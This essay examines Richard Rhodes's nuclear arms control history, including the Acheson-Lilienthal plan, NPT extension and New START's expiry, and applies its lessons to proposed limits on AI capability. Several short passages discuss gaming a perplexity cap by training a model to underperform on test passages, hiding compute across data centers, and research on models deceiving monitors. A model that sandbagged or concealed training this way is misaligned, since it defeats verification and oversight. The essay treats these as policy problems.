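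But Iraq had destroyed other banned weapons without keeping records, so it couldn't show they were gone. In 2002 the administration of George W. Bush claimed the nuclear program was back. Rhodes stresses that the case depended on two false claims, one about uranium from Niger and one about aluminum tubes for centrifuges. Inspectors returned that November and found no sign of a revived program, but the United States invaded in March 2003.

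Better records would have helped Iraq, though perhaps not enough. By early 2003 the inspectors were reporting the truth, but the US government had already made up its mind. Even accurate verification doesn't guarantee that a government will accept the findings.

### The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them. In return they got help with nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would work toward disarmament. The treaty's 25-year trial period ended in 1995, and its members had to decide whether to extend it. Many resented that the nuclear powers hadn't done their part, but the members extended the treaty permanently. Rhodes gives much of the credit to Thomas Graham, an American diplomat who spent two years lobbying governments in their own capitals rather than their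 delegates at the United Nations.

(Rhodes told Patel that the elder Bush's cuts came after this vote, but they came four years before it, which probably made Graham's job easier.)

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked well at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy worried about a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers, and today there are nine. The treaty isn't the only reason, though. Swedish scientists who had worked on a bomb told Rhodes they gave up because two Soviet hydrogen bombs could destroy their country.

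The extension also had a cost. Members without weapons had one real threat, which was to let the treaty lapse, and in 1995 they gave it up. They got a test ban in return, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it still isn't in force. The treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). (SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which also publishes Kristensen and Korda's estimates.)

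### The plan of 1946

Rhodes thinks the oldest design for a world without nuclear weapons is still the best. In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a panel led by David Lilienthal to work out how to control atomic energy internationally. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, taught the other panel members the physics. Rhodes told Patel that their report, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, is the only plan devised so far that "makes real sense" without a world government.

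In his summary, every country would be open to inspection whenever the inspectors chose. Each could still have nuclear power and nuclear medicine. If one started building a bomb, inspectors would notice at their next visit. The others could respond first with diplomacy, then with conventional war, and finally by building bombs of their own.

This leaves out the plan's main idea, which was that an international authority should own the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Lilienthal's panel thought that inspection alone would fail, because a plant that enriches uranium for power can also enrich it for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess the owner's intentions. Under the plan, a national enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its owner said it was for. The panel also wanted to spread the plants among several countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory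 would know that its rivals could seize others.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly Wall Street financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch wanted to know what would happen to a country that cheated. "Where's your army?" he asked Oppenheimer, in Rhodes's telling. Oppenheimer replied that cheating would be an act of war, so the other countries would be free to respond as they needed to. That didn't satisfy Baruch, who added automatic punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Rhodes says he also insisted that the United States keep its monopoly until everyone else had signed.

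Rhodes is probably too hard on him. The original plan also let the United States keep its bombs during a transition, and Rhodes says the Soviets could never have accepted an American monopoly. They proposed the opposite order, destroying the bombs first and agreeing on controls later. Stalin already had his own bomb project. Rhodes also concedes the plan couldn't have worked in 1946, because nobody had the surveillance to support it.

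### Deterrence without weapons

Rhodes takes from the plan the idea that countries could deter one another without any existing weapons, through their known ability to rebuild them. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Missouri to Moscow. If both sides take the warheads off their missiles and store them ten miles down the road, an attack takes about three hours. If there are no warheads at all, it takes six months to a year. Nunn calls this "delayed deterrence." Rhodes argues that it would still deter, because deterrence depends on how certain retaliation is, not how fast it comes. At worst, he says, the world would be back where it is today.

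The middle step has a precedent. China kept its warheads apart from its missiles for decades, and Kristensen and Korda think it still stores the great majority that way. Separate storage adds hours before a launch, which help most against mistakes. The officer who told Brzezinski that 2,000 warheads were coming would have had plenty of time to discover that the warning came from a practice tape. But a few storage sites are easier to destroy in a surprise attack than missiles on submarines. China now seems to be moving away from the practice. It may have put about 34 warheads on missiles, and the Pentagon believes it is preparing to launch on warning of an attack.

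The last step is harder to defend. Patel objected that the cheater might have a bomb before the others had finished with diplomacy, and that they would be behind because they had dismantled theirs. Rhodes answered that everyone would already know how to build one, which is true, but the cheater would still have a head start.

Suppose every country needs 12 months to build a bomb. One starts secretly in January, inspectors discover it at the end of March, and the others negotiate for three months before they start too. The cheater has a bomb the next January and its rivals have theirs in July, which gives it a six-month monopoly. If building a bomb took only three months, the monopoly would still last six months, but it would begin on the day the inspectors found out. A long breakout time (the time a state needs to gain a forbidden capability after it abandons a limit) therefore gives the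 other countries nine months to stop the cheater before it has a bomb, but only quick detection and a quick response can shorten the monopoly.

The American monopoly after 1945 suggests that a six-month nuclear monopoly might be worth little. The United States had one for four years, and it didn't keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or stop it from building a bomb. Rhodes calls the early American arsenal "a big bluff." During the Berlin blockade of 1948, Washington sent B-29 bombers to England that weren't equipped to carry nuclear weapons. This is encouraging for abolition, but it's a single case, and a more ruthless government might have gained more from its monopoly. The economist Thomas Schelling made a stronger objection in 2009. He thought that in a world without nuclear weapons, a dozen countries would have plans to rebuild them quickly and to attack one another's plants first,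 so every crisis would be a nuclear crisis.

Rhodes's estimate that rearming would take six months to a year also assumes that countries have given up much more than their warheads. By Kristensen and Korda's count, the United States stores nearly 20,000 plutonium pits (the cores of warheads) in Texas. A country that abolished its weapons but kept its pits could rearm much sooner.

### The last few weapons

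Small amounts of cheating matter more as the totals fall. If two countries have 1,000 warheads each and one hides five more, the balance barely changes. If they have five each, the hidden five double one side's arsenal. If all countries have agreed to have none, one that hides five is the only nuclear power.

Nobody knows how to rule out that a country has hidden five bombs. Suppose a country has made 100 tonnes of plutonium and its records are accurate to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is one tonne, enough for more than 150 bombs at the six kilograms used in the Nagasaki bomb. Inspectors are much worse at finding material hidden long ago than at finding factories, which are large and take years to build. Rhodes made the same point in 2007, when he told the Carnegie audience that inspections can't solve the problem because the plutonium for a bomb is about the size of a drinking glass.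 He sounded more confident when Patel asked how many of the world's warheads inspectors had accounted for. He answered "All," then made an exception for North Korea, but international inspectors don't count the nuclear powers' warheads.

For the last step, he suggested a small stock of weapons under international control, with the parts stored in different places. But somebody would have to decide when to assemble and use them, and whether one country could veto the decision, which is the same question Baruch raised.

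### The campaign for abolition

Rhodes took his optimism partly from four former officials: George Shultz, Henry Kissinger, William Perry (Clinton's secretary of defense) and Nunn. In January 2007 they called in *The Wall Street Journal* for a world free of nuclear weapons. Rhodes told the Carnegie audience, a few days after attending the group's second meeting, that abolition had until then been mostly a cause for private citizens and marchers. Even Perle came to the meeting, though he had voted against the idea the year before. The plan was for an American president to offer at the United Nations to give up the country's nuclear weapons if everyone else would too. Members of the group briefed Bush and Cheney and heard nothing back. Barack Obama endorsed the project, and in 2009, as president, committed the United States to the goal.

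Rhodes thinks the group's real motive was the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the fear that the next terrorists would have a nuclear weapon. He reported that Nunn put the odds of a nuclear explosion in the United States within ten years at 50 percent, and that Perry called it certain. No such explosion had happened when the ten years ended in 2017, so Perry was wrong, though Nunn's estimate could still have been right.

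The Physics World reviewer thinks Rhodes is very good at exposing other people's inflated threats but inflates one himself when he claims that someone will use nuclear weapons as long as they exist. The reviewer also points out that Rhodes twice suggests going to war, as a last resort, to disarm a country that refuses to give up its weapons, and objects that such wars would kill a great many people, whereas nuclear weapons have killed nobody since 1945. The reviewer would rather leave the weapons alone and let them "rust in peace," since more countries dropped weapons programs than started them in the period the book covers.

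Perkovich's criticism is less sweeping. He agrees disarmament may be technically possible, but thinks some governments will keep finding power and security in nuclear weapons. Woolf likewise doubted that other nuclear powers would follow the United States and Russia in cutting their arsenals.

Rhodes's answer to all of them is that "the world would rise up against cheaters." His own cases cast doubt on this. The United States went to war with Iraq, which had stopped its nuclear weapons program, and nobody has stopped North Korea, which now has about 60 warheads.

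### The record since 2010

Rhodes told Patel that the world still had 30,000 to 40,000 nuclear weapons. The real number is about a third of that. These are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026:

| Country | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Total, including retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
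| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The world total of nuclear warheads is down by more than 80 percent from its peak and still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired years ago. The number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in 2025. China's stockpile has grown by more than three-quarters since 2020, and in March 2026 France announced that it would build more warheads and stop publishing its total. Woolf and Perkovich have turned out to be better forecasters than Rhodes. All nine nuclear-armed countries are also modernizing their weapons.

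The biggest success of the period was New START, which Obama signed with Russia in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. The numbers in the table are higher partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead and left out tactical weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

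No legal limit has replaced New START. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year after it expired, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Trump wants a better treaty, preferably one that includes China, but China refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. When asked, the American official responsible for arms control said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to do so, according to *State Department Official*, a report on Antiwar.com.

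With the treaty gone, practical difficulties still limit how quickly each side could deploy more warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes what each could add. The United States could load hundreds of stored bombs and cruise missiles onto its bombers within days or weeks, at some risk of accident or theft. It could realistically put another 400 to 500 warheads on its submarines, but each submarine would have to come into port, and the job would take many months. Its land-based missiles could go from 400 warheads to 800, though part of that increase would take several years. Russia could add about 400 warheads on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, puts the time needed at weeks to add hundreds of weapons and a few years to double the deployed forces.

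The two governments can still watch each other by satellite. After Russia stopped sharing data, American analysts could still tell that it hadn't gone far over the limits, though they suspected it had slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. So a large buildup would be hard to hide, but a small one probably wouldn't be. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in June that the hotlines still work, as do the arrangements covering missile launches and large exercises (Kunitsyna, in *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*).

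There is very little negotiation. In October Ryabkov said Russia and the United States had no dialogue on arms control beyond occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events, as reported in RIA Novosti's *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков* (2026). On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and wouldn't force anyone to comply.

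## What Rhodes and his readers say about limits on AI

Rhodes has said little about AI, mostly in answer to interviewers' questions. When he spoke to Patel in May 2023, he didn't know that *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* had a following among AI researchers. Patel told him that these researchers saw their own field in the early chapters, where a few physicists notice the first hints of something enormous. Rhodes later said AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy." He said that some people were terrified and others were ignoring the problem. He also said it was certainly right to try laws, which had achieved some success with nuclear weapons.

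Rhodes was more interested in unintended consequences. He told Patel that every country that worked on the bomb expected it to increase national power, but it ended up limiting that power because large-scale war became too dangerous. He said Patel's question about AI had been on his mind throughout, but he didn't suggest what AI's unintended consequence might be.

Later that year he sounded less alarmed. He told Walker that the fear of AI reminded him of the moral panics over novels, films, comic books, television and video games, and that it would settle down as those had. He did worry that people would no longer be able to tell truth from lies, and said he had no idea what would happen then. He also made fun of AI companies that ask senators for regulation, giving their message as "don't make me shut down. I'm getting rich here." (He had asked an AI program to write in the style of Richard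 Rhodes, and found the result "gassy.")

Rhodes was still talking about moral panic in the summer of 2026, when he was 89, according to The Information's *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author* (2026). He said that people fear every new technology will destroy the world. Preachers called coal the "devil's excrement," and people protested against the car too. He thinks society slowly develops legal, moral and cultural controls for each invention. He is now writing a comic novel in which very stupid robots take over the world. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had ordered 100 copies of his book, and he spoke to its employee book club late in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, identifies with Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under human control. Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly"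 at 25 percent.

None of these remarks is a proposal for an AI treaty. The comment about laws comes closest, but he may have meant ordinary domestic laws.

Rhodes's history of panics is less reassuring than he makes it sound. The preachers were wrong about the devil, but coal smoke later killed a great many people, and Rhodes told Walker that the world needs energy sources that don't produce carbon. Slow controls work when the early harms are small enough to learn from, as they were with cars. The harm from a nuclear war would be too great for that, which is why Rhodes wants to get rid of the weapons beforehand. He also expects new technologies to spread slowly, citing the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti's finding that a new energy source takes about 50 years to reach a tenth of the market and another 50 to reach half. But energy sources need mines, pipelines and power stations, while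 AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own, so there may be much less time to build the controls.

### What readers take from the books

Much of readers' enthusiasm for Rhodes is for his storytelling. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, praises how he combines popular science with history. But *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* is an odd guide to limits, because most of it is about a project that succeeded. *Notes on Dark Sun*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that its sequel, *Dark Sun*, fits the present better. The sequel describes a country that already has a powerful technology and is scaling it up, while racing a communist rival, leaking secrets and running short of computing power.

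*Arsenals of Folly* covers negotiation more fully than Rhodes's other histories, and readers who work on AI policy have drawn several lessons from it. One is that leaders need to understand the technology as well as care about it. Reagan cared a great deal about nuclear war, but he never seems to have understood why a missile shield would frighten the side without one. The lesson is sensible, but understanding wasn't enough at Reykjavik either, since Gorbachev understood the problem very well and still wouldn't give up the word "laboratory."

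Another lesson is to avoid humiliating a rival, since the Soviet buildup followed the retreat from Cuba. The obvious AI parallel is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022 and gave Beijing a strong reason to build its own. But the restrictions slow China down in the meantime, so the Cuban example isn't enough to judge whether they're a good idea.

The most useful lesson seems to be to check that a race exists before joining it. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany decided against a full-scale program in June 1942, the same summer the US Army set up the Manhattan Project. Rhodes told Patel that the Allies could have found out only through a spy, and they didn't have one. So the scientists were reasonable to assume the worst in 1942. It's harder to defend what happened once they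 had better information. Only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left because there was no German bomb to beat. (Rhodes dates this to Germany's defeat in May 1945, but Rotblat left in late 1944.) Rhodes thinks somebody would have built the bomb anyway, though perhaps not so fast.

China is openly competing in AI, and its companies publish strong models that anyone can download, but its goal is less clear. The interviewer in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* treats both countries' goals as an open question, and says the one that gets the most American attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If Beijing cares more about getting ordinary AI into its factories, an American crash program to reach AGI first would be another race in which the rival wasn't competing.

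### The case against the nuclear comparison

There is a good case that nuclear history is a poor guide to limiting AI. Governments owned every warhead, while private companies own most of the leading AI systems. Warheads have no civilian use, so the superpowers could scrap tens of thousands of them without disrupting hospitals or offices. A bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make, whereas a trained model is a file that can be easily copied. After August 1945 people knew what an atomic bomb did, but Rhodes and Amodei disagree about whether AI threatens civilization at all.

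The comparison can also do harm. *Notes on Dark Sun* links the recent popularity of Rhodes's first book to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays that predicted, and arguably promoted, a new Manhattan Project for AI. People who think they are at the start of another Manhattan Project are likely to want secrecy and speed, which make arms control harder to negotiate.

The usual reply is that the same methods of negotiation can work for AI even if the technologies are very different. Neither the exchange of data on arsenals at Reykjavik nor the later, separate agreement on medium-range missiles depended on the physics of fission.

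The methods of nuclear arms control depended on some facts about the weapons. Negotiators had something to count, inspectors had something to look at, and the United States and the Soviet Union both had far more warheads than they needed. Whether AI has similar features is a practical question, and the answer varies a lot by feature.

### Whether there is such a thing as enough

A country that kept a minimum deterrent lost little by giving up its other warheads. AI has no obvious equivalent, a level beyond which more capability adds little. A model that is better at finding software flaws, designing drugs or writing code is worth more to its owner, and a model that is good at AI research can help to build the next one. Some military uses may level off, since a country doesn't need to break into the same network twice. But a government that agreed to stop improving its AI would knowingly give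 up medical advances and economic growth as well as weapons.

So a country needs another reason to stop, and the best one is the danger to itself. Self-interest was enough for the nuclear cuts of 1991. If a government thought it might lose control of a more capable system, it would have a selfish reason not to build one, whatever its rival did. It would also want its rival to hold back, which is an unusually strong form of Gorbachev's common security. But this works only if leaders believe in the danger. If they see AI as Rhodes does, as the latest in a long line of panics, they will consider only what they would lose by stopping.

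### What to count

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web (November 2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

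To calculate it, you show the model a passage and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. Roughly, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

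It is attractive because it gives negotiators a single number that anyone with access to the model can check. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

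Kaplan's objections are strong, and the last one has a close nuclear precedent. The first American-Soviet limits on offensive missiles, in 1972, counted launchers rather than warheads, and both countries went on adding warheads to each missile. In the same way, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a job without making it any better at predicting text, so a company near the perplexity limit would put its effort into that. A company could also easily game the limit by training a model to do badly on the test passages while keeping the rest of its skills.

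The main alternative is to limit computing power, but Kaplan's post also points to a problem with that. He wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 operations. If training methods became four times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^26 operations would after two years allow a model that would have needed 1.6 × 10^27 at the start. The cap would have to keep falling to hold capabilities at the same level, and START I took nine years to negotiate.

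A crude count can still be useful. START I counted a bomber carrying many bombs as one warhead, and the arsenals still shrank. But both sides wanted them to shrink, whereas a company or country that wanted to get around a perplexity cap could easily do so.

### What inspectors could see

Chips are the easiest part of AI to verify. The most advanced ones depend on a few suppliers, such as ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the circuits. A guest in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion advised European leaders to build on that kind of strength. Large data centers are also hard to hide, because they need a lot of land, power and cooling.

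Inspectors could try keeping accounts of computation, similar to the uranium accounts that persuaded people South Africa had disarmed. A data center with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that on average, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. If inspectors can account for all but 1 percent, the owner could hide about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far too few for a training run of 10^26. But with ten such centers, the missing 1 percent would add up to 1.3 × 10^26, and an owner who could split the work among them could hide the whole run.

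The harder problem is knowing what the chips are being used for. The same data center can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Lilienthal's panel had the same problem with enrichment plants in 1946, and wanted an international authority to own them. Doing this for AI would mean taking the largest data centers away from some of the richest companies in the world. Putting monitoring equipment on the chips would probably be easier, if both sides could trust the equipment.

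Finished models are even harder to find. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a drive much smaller than the drinking glass to which Rhodes compared the plutonium for a bomb, so an inspector has almost no chance of finding it. A hidden model is less dangerous than a hidden warhead, though, because its owner still needs a lot of chips to run many copies.

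Rhodes's own answer to the problem of verification was openness. He told Walker that abolishing nuclear weapons requires what the physicist Niels Bohr called a completely open world, in which countries share what they know as scientists do. Patel recalled from the book that the Soviets guessed at the American bomb project partly because the leading physicists had stopped publishing, so earlier openness had made the later secrecy noticeable. Openness is harder to apply to AI, because a company that published its best model to prove it was within the limits would be giving the model away, whereas a country that published everything about its bombs would still leave others with the long job of making the plutonium.

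### Breakout time

Rhodes thinks rebuilding nuclear weapons from nothing would take six months to a year. The equivalent breakout time for AI depends almost entirely on what an agreement forbids.

If an agreement bans only the use of a dangerous model that already exists, breakout takes about as long as switching the model on. If it bans training such a model but leaves the chips in place, the data center described above could do 10^26 operations in 29 days, and inspectors who came every three months could arrive two months too late. If countries got rid of the chips themselves, breakout could take years, because chip factories are slow to build, but hospitals and offices would lose their AI too.

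So a ban on training needs continuous monitoring and a response that governments have agreed on in advance. As with nuclear weapons, every delay in noticing or responding would add to the cheater's lead. Nobody knows how much that lead would be worth. The United States gained surprisingly little from its four-year nuclear monopoly, but bombs don't help design better bombs, while an AI that speeds up AI research might turn a lead of a few months into a much longer one.

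### The laboratory problem

The fight over SDI suggests that any exception for research will cause trouble, and the trouble would be worse for AI. Gorbachev's proposal to allow SDI work in the laboratory but not in space made some sense, because a missile shield protects no one while it is still in the laboratory. With AI, most of the dangerous work happens in the laboratory. A company that trains a far more capable model has already built what worries its rivals, even if it never releases the model, and it can immediately use the model for its own research.

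A ban on all research would also be a mistake. Researchers need capable models to learn how to control them, and a government would be foolish to agree to stay ignorant. But it is hard to study how a model deceives its monitors without learning something about how to make deceptive models, and an outsider could easily mistake one project for the other.

Research exemptions also have supporters with something to gain. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a review of the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, describes what Wilson calls the "doctrine of development without deployment," which paid for much Cold War science. According to Wilson, experts at universities and think tanks gained money and power by advising the government and campaigning for arms control. That's an uncomfortable precedent for AI companies that want limits but also want to keep building. Rhodes's joke about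 the companies and the senators makes the same point. Still, a person can profit from a policy and be right about it, and the scientists who wanted to keep missile defenses undeployed had good strategic reasons.

An exemption might work if it allowed research on existing models but banned training more capable ones, with inspectors watching the largest data centers. The ban would at least apply to something inspectors could observe. It would still need a definition of "more capable," and Kaplan's reply to OpenAI shows how far the companies are from agreeing on one.

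### What governments have proposed

OpenAI's proposal is for an agreement among companies. Agreements between states are much vaguer, and no treaty yet limits how capable AI may become.

The United States and China have agreed on at least one narrow principle. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and neither can check that the other is keeping it. But arms control has often started with agreements not to do things that nobody wanted to do anyway.

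The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made a broader proposal that nations agree humans must always keep control of AI. His office set out the proposal in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) and warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

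The compact sets no numerical limit, so it avoids the argument over perplexity, but governments could easily sign it and carry on as before. Its most promising part is incident disclosure, which resembles the data exchanges under the INF Treaty more than the grand bargain at Reykjavik. Governments could start on it without first agreeing on how to measure AI or whether Rhodes is right to call the fear of AI a panic.
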